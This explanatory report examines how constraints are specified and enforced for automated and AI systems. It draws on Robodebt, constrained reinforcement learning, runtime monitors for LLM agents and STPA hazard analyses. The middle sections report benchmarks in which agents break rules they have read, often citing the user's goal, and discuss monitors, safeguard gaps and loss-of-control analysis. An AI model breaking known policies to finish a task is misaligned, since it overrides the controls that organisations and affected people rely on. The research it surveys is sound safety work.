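*High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (Dino, 2026) describes a 2026 case that reveals another gap. A man worked casually at a grocery store while receiving a benefit. His weekly payslips did not list the days he worked, so nobody could match all his earnings to the right fortnights. He argued that officials therefore could not count the income at all, but the court held that they must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it. The rule for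 debts should therefore say "income earned, derived or received in *f*".

The date of receipt is also a stand-in for the date of earning, but the Social Security Act provides for it, whereas officials adopted averaging without legal authority. Using the date of receipt also distorts income less. It might move a week's pay into the next fortnight, but in the earlier example of a person who worked for half the year, averaging moved A$13,000 into fortnights when the person earned nothing.

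Even the corrected rule cannot detect a pay record that lists someone else's wages. The formulas in He et al. have a similar limit. The airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation after any of its flights has flown. The formula requires that an earlier status check on that reservation returned "true". If the status data are out of date, the agent can satisfy the formula and still break the policy.

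An agent can break an organisation's policy because it lacks a relevant fact. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases where this happens even though the action looks valid and the user has approved it. For instance, an agent might email a file to a contact without being able to see that the contact has left the company. Rewording the rule would not help, because the agent would still lack that information.

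### Never, rarely, or within a budget

A constraint also needs a mathematical form. Let *T* be the number of decisions, *sₜ* the state of the system after decision *t*, and *U* the set of states to prevent. Three common forms are:

**Never enter:** *sₜ* ∉ *U* for every *t* from 1 to *T*

**Probability limit:** P(*sₜ* ∈ *U* for at least one *t*) ≤ δ

**Cost budget:** E[*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c_T*] ≤ *d*

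Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of any violation, *cₜ* is the cost of the harm done by decision *t*, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and *d* is the budget.

The cost budget is common in constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the constrained version, it learns to collect as much as it can while staying within the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the budget's popularity to the fact that costs add up in the same way as rewards, which makes the mathematics convenient. A budget also suits problems where only the total matters, such as the energy an electric car uses to reach a charging station before its battery runs out.

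Small probabilities add up quickly. If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the agency would need a violation rate of about one in 19,500 decisions. For 500,000 decisions, it would need a rate of about one in 9.7 million.

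Violations that share a cause, by contrast, tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a rule in the software is wrong, and that if it is, all 1,000 decisions are violations. The table compares the two situations under a probability limit of 1 per cent and a budget of one expected violation.

| | Independent errors | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | 63% | 0.1% |
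| Expected number of violations | 1 | 1 |
| Never enter | Rejects | Rejects |
| Probability limit of 1% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Budget of one expected violation | Accepts | Accepts |

The shared rule satisfies the probability limit because a violation is unlikely, even though it would harm everyone at once. The budget does not distinguish the two cases. An agency worried about another Robodebt would have to limit the number of people a single error can affect, for example by first applying each new rule to a small group.

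Wachi and colleagues link two of the forms through an inequality in which the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 expected violations guarantees a chance of at most 5 per cent. This guarantee can be needlessly strict, since the shared rule has 1 expected violation but only a 0.1 per cent chance of any violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable budget can imply a probability limit but is not equivalent to one.

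A budget can also hide severe harm. If an agency allows an average loss of A$10 per decision, it stays within budget whether it takes A$10 from each of 1,000 people or A$10,000 from one of them, even though that one person could lose their home.

The problem gets worse if good results can cancel out bad ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Some developers give each of a language model's answers a harm score, positive if it is unsafe and negative if it is safe, and train the model under the constraint that the average be zero or less. If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, which is within the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average was already within the limit while nearly half its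 answers were unsafe. Further training on the average did not make it safer. They then counted every negative score as zero, which would raise the average in the example to +2.5, over the limit. Training on these scores reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Meeting a constraint in training is also a matter of probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the standard method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the constraint even on average, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. Mestres and colleagues prove a related guarantee for robots, which weakens with each training update. If each update has a 0.01 per cent chance of going wrong, the guarantee holds after 1,000 updates with a probability of at least 90 per cent. They trained a humanoid robot and a small drone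 this way, but acknowledge that these runs did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

In a debt scheme, each form suits a different constraint. "Never" fits the ban on notices based only on an average, because software can check each notice before it goes out. A probability limit fits errors in employers' pay records, because nobody can rule them out. A budget is reasonable for missed overpayments, because a dollar recovered from one file makes up for a dollar missed in another.

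### Where a constraint can live

Developers and managers can enforce a constraint in at least four places. The table applies each to the rule against unsupported debts.

| Place | In a debt scheme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train a model not to propose debts without evidence | The model acquires a tendency, which may give way in an unfamiliar case |
| Check on outputs | A separate program compares each proposed notice with the rule before sending it | The check is only as good as the rule and the data |
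| Permissions | The matching software has no access to the collection system | The software cannot collect correct debts either |
| Human procedure | An officer reviews the evidence | Officers get tired, rushed or used to agreeing |

Dobbe wrote in 2022 that training constraints into a model was notoriously hard and that no workable solution existed at scale. Dobbe also warned that an objective function can implicitly cover many dangerous situations that no one has described. For example, a developer who writes "maximise recovered debt minus complaints" never has to consider what happens to a person who is too ill to complain.

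Human procedures also have limits. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to approving them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes a similar problem with its first design for an app that recommends hiking trails. The design had a dashboard for monitoring problems, but nothing ensured that an operator would keep looking at it after many alerts.

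An agency can use all four, but they are not independent barriers if they rely on the same data. If a model, a checking program and an officer all use an averaged figure labelled "fortnightly income", the same false debt could pass all three.

### How well trained-in rules hold

Recent tests suggest that AI agents often break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights in simulated workplaces. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still needed a second signature. The right choice was to stop and report back.

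| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to complete the task and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped. Half of the added violations came before any reminder.

Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. When agents were under pressure to finish, the text of the rule had appeared in 99.1 per cent of the runs that violated a document's rule. In 89 per cent of a sample of those runs, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason.

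These rates would be lower in ordinary work, where goals and rules conflict less often. When models were under pressure to finish, the share of runs in which they violated rules in documents ranged from 1.0 to 89.7 per cent across models, and one model often avoided violations partly because it did not carry out the task. But an organisation most needs its constraints to hold when goals and rules conflict. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, an agency would expect about ten violations in 1,000 such conflicts.

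*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar spread when it gave 12 models performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent and were at least 25 per cent for most models. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, so a model's ability to recognise a violation is weak evidence that it will avoid one.

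### What external checks add

He and colleagues put the rules outside the model. People first use a language model to help turn a written policy into formulas, then check the result by hand. Before acting, the agent writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that every branch of the plan satisfies the formulas. A monitor then checks each action before it runs and blocks any that would violate a formula. After a block, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

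The system had no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. The best of the other methods reached 93 per cent on one set of tasks, and some were much worse. He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, which makes the perfect score less surprising. If a formula had omitted part of the airline's policy, an agent could have broken that part and still scored 100 per cent. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

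The results on usefulness are more informative, because an agent that did nothing would also have had no violations. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without a violation 88 per cent of the time with He and colleagues' system, compared with 56 per cent with the best alternative. But on a set of longer tasks, no model succeeded more than 19 per cent of the time with the system. Writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks. An agency could easily spend that long on a rule that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

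*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking an action can raise an agent's task completion rate, because some wrong actions change the data in ways the agent cannot repair. However, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which also enforces rules outside the model, reports that a critical challenge in field testing was finding rules strict enough to constrain an agent but loose enough to let it work.

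Most monitors look only one or a few steps ahead, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (He et al., 2026). They can block a wrong action but cannot make a necessary one happen. The paper gives the example of an agent that must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can stop the agent from writing, but if the agent forgets to read the file, there is no action to block. The paper's system therefore checks that the plan includes the later step. The same problem applies to a debt scheme's constraint that the agency must find wrong debts and repay the money. Software can block a notice, but somebody has to make sure that the refund goes out.

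### A calendar agent, from loss to check

Doshi and colleagues work through a small example from the first loss to a formal check. Their agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with an existing meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and sends the people affected an email that reveals the appointment.

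Doshi and colleagues start by using a version of STPA to identify losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about a change.

Emails about an event must contain only its essential details, with no private information unless the user has explicitly allowed it. When the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else attending.

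The specifications require all details of an event to be kept private from people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information must be kept from at least the same people. No email may contain information that must be kept from its recipient. Every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each person attending.

The specifications replace "private" with a test of whether the recipient is on the event's attendee list, which the calendar already holds. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so an email to Bob cannot mention it, and nobody has to judge whether the title is embarrassing. However, the rule also hides harmless events from people who are not attending, and it does not stop a meeting's description from revealing one attendee's salary to the others. The specification also reduces "promptly" to a fixed order of actions with no time limit, so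 an agent that waited a day between them would comply.

**Enforcement.** Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's actions into four groups:

- Block private information from going into an email to someone who may not see it.
- Require an email to each attendee after a change.
- Allow the first such email without asking the user.
- Ask the user to confirm doubtful cases.

The rule about derived information is the hardest to enforce. Once the agent has listed the calendar events, any of them can influence what the model writes next. A developer could block all emails after that, but then the agent could not tell Bob that the meeting had moved. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

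To check the design, the researchers described the tools, messages, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps in place, it found none. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants, so the rules did not block everything.

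The result is a proof about a model of the system, and it covers only sequences up to a fixed length, so it would have missed a leak that needed more steps. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With three tools, there are 243 possible orders of five calls and about 3.5 billion orders of 20, even before counting different events and recipients. Doshi and colleagues had also not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls, so their check shows only that the rules are consistent and would prevent the leak if enforced.

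Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so that every tool has labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. The most important assumption is that these labels are correct. The researchers expect organisations to be able to trust labels on their own tools, but outside tools would need trusted suppliers or some form of certification.

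Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails that draw on private entries, and 1 per cent of those entries are mistakenly labelled "public". About ten emails could leak private information, while the program enforcing the rules would report no violations. The rule still has the form "never", but its protection is only as reliable as the labels. Labels are easy to get wrong. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs of AI agents by hand, they changed 32 of the original labels for whether a run broke a policy.

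In a debt scheme, the most useful label would record the origin of each income figure, such as "payslip", "employer's pay record" or "average". A program could then block a notice if "average" was the only origin. The agency would have to keep the label with the figure when another program copied it. Otherwise, an average could be relabelled "fortnightly income" after one transfer.

### When stopping is not safe

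Fail-safe railway signals work because a stopped train is usually safe. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* follows the same principle. If the policy checker has an error, the system blocks the agent's actions by default, "prioritizing safety over availability".

Stopping a machine is not always safe. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop could spill the soup and scald the child, so the paper's requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake.

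A benefits system has this problem all the time. "Block on error" is a sensible default for the part of the system that collects debts, because blocking a debt notice leaves money with the recipient. It is a dangerous default for the part that pays benefits, because blocking a payment withholds money the recipient needs to live on.

Australia faced a version of this choice in October 2026. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that the employment department was about to resume cancelling the benefits of people who had not met compulsory requirements. The department had paused the cancellations because it had administered the law incorrectly. Before the pause, it had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a year. *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*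 (The Point, 2026) reports warnings from welfare groups that people could be left without money for food or rent. The pause was a safe way to stop because it halted the penalties while payments continued.

The earlier example of 1,000 people with a mismatch, 300 of whom were overpaid, can show what each default would have cost in a scheme like Robodebt. Suppose all 1,000 are on benefits, each overpayment was A$2,000, and the agency needs 20 weeks to get the pay records.

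| Default during the 20 weeks | Cost to recipients | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Collect A$100 a fortnight, as if every debt were real | The 700 people who owe nothing lose A$700,000 | Refunds, appeals and possibly compensation |
| Stop benefits of A$700 a fortnight until the person answers | Up to A$7 million | Back payments and appeals |
| Suspend recovery and keep paying | No money, though an open case can still cause worry | A$600,000 arrives 20 weeks late, which costs about A$11,500 at 5 per cent interest |

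Stopping benefits is the worst option because a past overpayment does not show that someone is ineligible now. Suspending recovery is by far the cheapest, even if the delay makes a tenth of the real debts unrecoverable, which would cost the agency another A$60,000.

Continuing to pay costs more when current eligibility is in doubt. In the earlier fraud-score example, the model flagged 800 people who were cheating and 4,950 who were honest. With ten officers, the average wait for a check is about 2.4 weeks. At A$350 a week, continuing to pay everyone flagged would give the cheats about A$670,000 during that wait, while suspending everyone flagged would withhold about A$4.2 million from honest people. With only two officers, both amounts would be five times as large. If payments continue, the agency bears the cost of its own backlog, which gives it a reason to hire more officers. If payments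 are suspended, most of the cost falls on claimants, who cannot hire officers to shorten the wait.

The case for stopping payments would be stronger if most of the flagged people were cheating. But the agency can try to recover an overpayment later, while paying someone the missed benefits does not undo an eviction.

Suspending debt recovery can also hurt people outside the dispute. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the Australian government paused a series of tax office letters in November 2026 after critics compared them with Robodebt. The letters concerned a charge on employers who do not pay their workers' retirement contributions in full and on time, and the tax office said it had collected A$2.2 billion in such liabilities. If a pause delays collection from an employer that owes the money, its workers may wait longer for their contributions.

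A benefits agency could use something like the robot's controlled braking. When its software or evidence is in doubt, it could keep paying each person at the last confirmed rate, freeze all collections and send urgent cases to officers. It should also ask for information without naming a debt, because a letter that demands A$5,200 but adds "recovery suspended" could still frighten someone who owes nothing.

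The suspension also needs an end date, or people could spend years under suspicion. In the High Court case about weekly payslips, the income dated from 2014 and 2015, the agency obtained the tax data in 2019, and the court ruled in 2026. Legal Aid NSW, a state legal service, responded by again supporting the royal commission's recommendation of a six-year limit on recovering social security debts. Under such a limit, an agency that suspends recovery would eventually have to find its evidence or drop the debt.

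## What hazard analyses of AI systems have found

Software can enforce only the rules that somebody has written, and safety rules start from a list of hazards. If unsupported debts are not on the list, nobody will write a check to block them. Researchers have begun to draw up these lists for AI systems, mostly with STPA. Their studies give good evidence that STPA works on AI systems and finds hazards that testing the model alone would miss. There is much less evidence that the lists are complete or that they have made anyone safer.

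### Three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues chose three systems that differ in the type of model and in how much control people keep. Their division of losses into three kinds came from this work.

| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A linear formula fitted to past cases | A program that learns doses by trial and error | A large generative model |
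| Who makes the decision | A doctor who sees the warning | The program, through a pump | An artist who writes the request and uses the result |
| Main sources for the analysis | A meeting with developers and a published paper | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

The later steps of STPA needed little change. To find unsafe control actions, the analysts still went through the handbook's four ways an action can be unsafe. A pump that releases too little insulin fits this scheme as well as a faulty valve does. Many other unsafe actions happen long before anyone uses the system. For example, a data team can choose the wrong clinical measurements for the sepsis model, or a developer can set an image filter so loosely that it lets harmful pictures through.

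The earlier steps needed more adaptation. Besides widening the list of losses, Rismani and colleagues drew their system boundaries around the work of collecting data, building the model and using it, rather than the model alone, because developers choose the data and the algorithm but have little control over what the model learns from them. They also let a component change roles in the control diagrams. For example, the sepsis program is an adviser if doctors may ignore it, but a controller if the hospital makes them follow it.

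One hazard identified in the analysis of the sepsis model is that a doctor misdiagnoses a baby. Even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable, the baby could die because the doctor trusted the warning too much or misunderstood it. The control diagram suggests three possible causes: the data team may have left out something that matters at this hospital, the developers may have trained the model badly, or the doctor may misunderstand what the warning means. Retraining the model would not correct the doctor's misunderstanding.

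Rismani and colleagues combined these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Their case studies give good reasons to look beyond the model, but they include no comparison with another method, and the analysts reasoned that the misdiagnosis could happen rather than observing it. Some of the hazards are also weak by the handbook's standards. For example, the hazard "The system creates a model or output that does not ..." defines danger as a departure from requirements, so it would not cover a harm like Robodebt's averaging.

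### When the system changes after the analysis

In all three cases, Rismani and colleagues found a kind of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI. Even if nothing breaks, a model's abilities can outgrow the safeguards when developers retrain or update it, or when people start using it for something new.

In a hypothetical example, people make a million images a day with an image generator, and 1 per cent of them are prohibited. A filter catches 99 per cent of those 10,000 images, so 100 get through. The developer then releases a model that follows requests more closely, and 5 per cent of images are now prohibited. At the same catch rate, 500 would get through. If the filter catches only 95 per cent of the new model's prohibited images, because its developers trained it on the old model's images, 2,500 get through. That is 25 times as many as before, although the filter has not changed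 and still scores 99 per cent on its original test.

Leveson already expects a similar scenario, in which systems drift towards higher risk as conditions change and safety measures decay. But retraining a model may make it behave differently in ways that nobody chose or wrote down, whereas an engineer who changes an ordinary program can usually list the changes. The insulin program can even change its dosing policy while a patient is using it.

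A hazard analysis of such a system therefore goes out of date, and whoever commissions it should decide in advance what will trigger a new one. Obvious triggers are a new version of the model, a new group of people and a new use for the same output. New uses matter for simple software too, as Robodebt's new use of the old yearly income totals showed.

### A developer that uses its own coding agents

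The same mismatch between abilities and safeguards turns up in a study of AI companies. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI developer whose own agents write and run code inside the company. They pieced this developer together from public documents, so the results do not describe any particular firm. They listed six losses:

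- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity in keeping to the company's ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- compliance with regulations, or legal standing
- human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

All six losses that Carlucci and colleagues list are losses to the company. They treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, because mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it also means that an injury to an outsider counts only if it harms the company, for example by damaging its reputation. A regulator would therefore need to start from a different list of losses.

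One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it acts. They derive three constraints from it:

1. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If the model exceeds what the safeguards can cover, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
3. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime and repair the harm. It must not restart the model until it has validated the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

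The first two are the usual constraints for preventing a hazard and responding to one. The third, about recovering from a loss, would have helped in Robodebt. After the first tribunal decision against averaging, DHS would have had to stop raising such debts until it had found everyone with the same kind of debt and checked the rule against the Social Security Act.

The word "match" is a problem, though, because a company has no common scale for a model's abilities and the strength of safeguards, as it does for the heights of a flood and a fence. It knows the abilities only from tests, which can miss some of them. Until the company specifies which test results require which safeguards, nobody can tell whether it has met the first constraint.

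The most solid findings concern published governance. Carlucci and colleagues used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which takes a description of how an organisation is supposed to work and checks whether every control task has someone to do it and feedback to guide them. They drew their description from developers' safety frameworks, other company reports and the law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, several of which concern who is responsible for what.

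| What the documents describe | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the model may access | Who keeps those limits up to date as the model's access grows |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk, which Californian law requires | Who carries them out |
| Reports of safety incidents to the regulator | Who makes them |
| An executive team that can approve temporary deployment before an audit is complete | Who can pause or restrict the model afterwards |

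Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have given these jobs to someone without announcing it. But outsiders can check these gaps by reading the same documents, and a company could close many of them by publishing a few job titles. The hazards are more tentative, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that any of them occurs in practice. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no figures for how often incidents happen.

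Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA worked in its standard form, whereas Rismani and colleagues found that it needed adapting. The systems each group chose may explain the difference. Carlucci and colleagues modelled only three controllers (a safety team, an engineer and the agent) and analysed losses that any company would recognise, so they did not have to decide what counts as a loss of creativity.

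In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) went through the parts of a simple control loop and wrote prompts about how AI could cause each part to go wrong. Other analysts can use these prompts on their own systems. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than today's. The prompts also do not fully cover AI that modifies its own training or systems with several AI agents. The gap in covering several agents already matters, because the typical developer in Carlucci and colleagues' study runs parallel agents that share findings and code.

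### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of expert time, which few developers of everyday software have. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner tried using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to do much of the work on an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested 20 stakeholders, from hikers to local businesses, and the analysis then grew quickly:

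- The 20 stakeholders had 145 possible losses.
- The 145 losses led to 1,159 hazards, or about eight each.
- The researchers and the model merged these into 50 distinct hazards.
- Each of the 50 had 10 to 15 possible remedies, which comes to at least 500 in all.

Working out the hazards for all 145 losses took a few minutes and cost less than US$2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of some useful ones, such as the app sending people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions. But a person still has to read the list, and Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They designed remedies for only three of the 50 hazards.

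The list would also have been shorter if the researchers had applied the handbook's criteria. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance. This describes a missing solution, and the lack of a dashboard harms nobody unless something else goes wrong. Even after merging, the list is at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas advise. The model has made it easy to produce candidate hazards, so the hard part is now deciding which of them matter. Hong and colleagues want developers to keep making that decision, and warn that people may rely on the model too much.

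Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to write about 250 loss scenarios for their coding agents. The scenarios were too specific to be useful, so the researchers had another copy of the model sort them into about 30 general types. They caution that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

### Applying STPA to the tool

A program that drafts hazard analyses can itself do harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a program and then applied STPA to it. They derived 29 principles for these tools. Twenty-one concern the content of an analysis, such as making every constraint measurable, and eight concern the software, such as recording every call to the language model.

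The tool's best feature is that it divides the work between ordinary code and a language model. The code creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, one of its actions and one of the four ways an action can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Six controllers with five actions each would produce 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 slots, and the model could not accidentally skip one. But the model also proposes the controllers. If it omits the debt collectors, the code creates no slots for them, and the analysis looks complete even though they are missing.

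Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five language models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list is not necessarily four times as good, since one analyst may split into four entries what another records as one. Still, two companies using the same tool with different models on the same product could end up with very different amounts of work.

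The researchers also tested whether the 21 principles about content changed the tool's behaviour. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without any principles to 1.85 with them, while a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless made almost no difference. This is a large effect, but the requests tested much the same qualities that the principles require. The scores don't show whether the resulting analyses missed fewer real hazards.

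Another result did not hold up when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with the randomness turned down. In an early run, the tool's analysis of itself mentioned all eight principles about machinery only when its instructions were most complete. In the repeat, it mentioned six of the eight when the instructions contained no principles and three when they contained all of them. The team reported this and concluded that their measure, which searches the text for key phrases, cannot show how well the instructions work. This is a good reason to distrust any study that relies on counts from a single run of a language model.

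### Comparisons with older methods

Even if STPA produces long lists, it may be no better than the older methods, FMEA and fault trees. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared all three. Twenty-one engineering and computing students, randomly divided into three groups of seven, applied the methods to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning device (TCAS).

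The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA led them to more distinct software safety requirements than the older methods did, but it also took longer, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the method rather than the extra time. For example, a group that finds 30 requirements in three hours is working at the same rate as one that finds 20 in two. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of hours. It would also assess the importance of each requirement, since a few that prevent deaths matter more than many trivial ones.

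Aviation authorities ran a larger evaluation with more experienced people. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 experts from the American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The participants did not learn which flaws had emerged in service until after their analysis, and the teams behind the original assessments had not known about those flaws either.

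The participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. This is better evidence than the blind comparisons Leveson and Thomas mention in their handbook without giving details. However, no group took a second look with the old methods, and a fresh team often notices things that the first one missed, whatever method it uses.

In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed on every question. All of them thought that STPA adds something to current practice, and they recommended including it in safety assessments. Most also believed it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. That answer deserves less weight, because everyone already knew what had gone wrong and some had missed part of the discussion about the aircraft.

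The participants did not speak for their agencies, and the project did not take any aircraft through a full certification with STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt also had a stake in the results, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. But the findings came from the participants, who had spent their careers with the older methods and had no obvious reason to favor a new one. It is reasonable to conclude that STPA finds some things that good engineers miss with current methods. The evidence is much weaker on how many it finds and what it misses.

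Both comparisons also used machines whose dangers are widely agreed on. Neither included a system that decides who gets a benefit. Analysts of such a system may disagree about what counts as a loss before they choose a method.

### How much the analyst matters

Two analysts who use STPA on the same system will probably produce different results, because they have to decide which losses count, where the system's boundary lies and who is a controller, and each choice affects the later steps. Carlucci and colleagues describe their own results as "one defensible application of each method". They say such variation is normal for qualitative methods, which aim to make judgements open to inspection rather than remove them. That is a fair defence for a team trying to improve a design, but it is less satisfactory for a regulator deciding whether a company has done enough, since the company can choose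 its analysts.

Comparing several analysts' lists, as Rismani and colleagues recommend, can also give a rough idea of how much everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards and another finds 24, with 12 on both lists. The second analyst has found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60 per cent. If the second analyst finds 60 per cent of all hazards, then 24 is 60 per cent of the total, and the total is

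20 × 24 / 12 = 40.

Between them they have found 32, so about eight are still missing.

The estimate depends on the two analysts working independently. If both make the same wrong assumption, the estimate will leave out any hazards they both miss because of it. Two analysts who took the same course could produce identical lists of 20 hazards and conclude that they had found everything. Language models may have this problem too, because they learn from much of the same text.

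Deciding which entries are the same is also difficult. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. An improved version that compared words still found fewer matches than a program that compared meanings, by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. If the two analysts above had recognised only six of their 12 shared hazards, they would have estimated a total of 80 instead of 40.

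Nobody knows every hazard in any real system, so no study can measure what share of them a method finds. Researchers could estimate that share by planting known flaws in a design, or by using systems whose flaws have since been discovered, as the aviation project did. The second approach is difficult with AI for now, because few AI systems have been in use for long without changing.

The people who test a method are often the people who developed it, as with PHASE and Tetteh and colleagues' tool. Thomas had a similar interest in the aviation evaluation. Students on a graduate course have tried out the PHASE guideline, but Rismani and colleagues used that trial mainly to improve it. Defenders of STPA can reply that it takes skill, so a test by beginners would be unfair. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an experienced facilitator and that success is limited without one.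 This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong, because any poor result can be blamed on the facilitator. The need for a facilitator also means that an agency whose staff have only read the handbook should expect less than the published studies achieved.

### From finding hazards to preventing harm

The value of a hazard analysis depends on what people do with it. Kroll and colleagues looked at disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and concluded that people had often known about the dangers beforehand. Some engineers knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold, but nobody brought that knowledge together where it could have stopped the launch. Operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, discounted incident reports because they were too confident in its design. Kroll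 and colleagues therefore criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to improve safety, and a hazard analysis can easily become one.

Robodebt fits the same pattern, since it continued despite legal advice and tribunal decisions against income averaging. A hazard analysis that listed "unsupported debt" first might have been set aside, as the unfinished legal opinion of 2018 was.

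Organisations can also have reasons to avoid finding hazards. The aviation experts said that manufacturers are reluctant to show regulators the results of better methods, because new concerns can delay certification and attract scrutiny that rivals using the old methods avoid. Regulators can change this incentive by requiring all manufacturers to do the same analysis, as the participants recommended.

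Some defenders would say it is unfair to ask for proof that hazard analysis reduces harm, because when an analysis succeeds, nothing happens. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about why companies hesitate to pay for this work. This is a real difficulty in aviation, where crashes are so rare that a regulator might wait decades to see whether a new method had prevented any.

Studies that follow an AI system from its hazard analysis into use and count the harm are hard to find. Many hazard analyses, including Doshi and colleagues' analysis of a calendar agent, end before the system is in use. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* examines a model that a large Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud. It identifies five types of hazard that could have occurred after the model's introduction and considers whether explaining the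 model's decisions would have helped with each. This is useful to cities considering similar models, but the paper does not measure actual harm.

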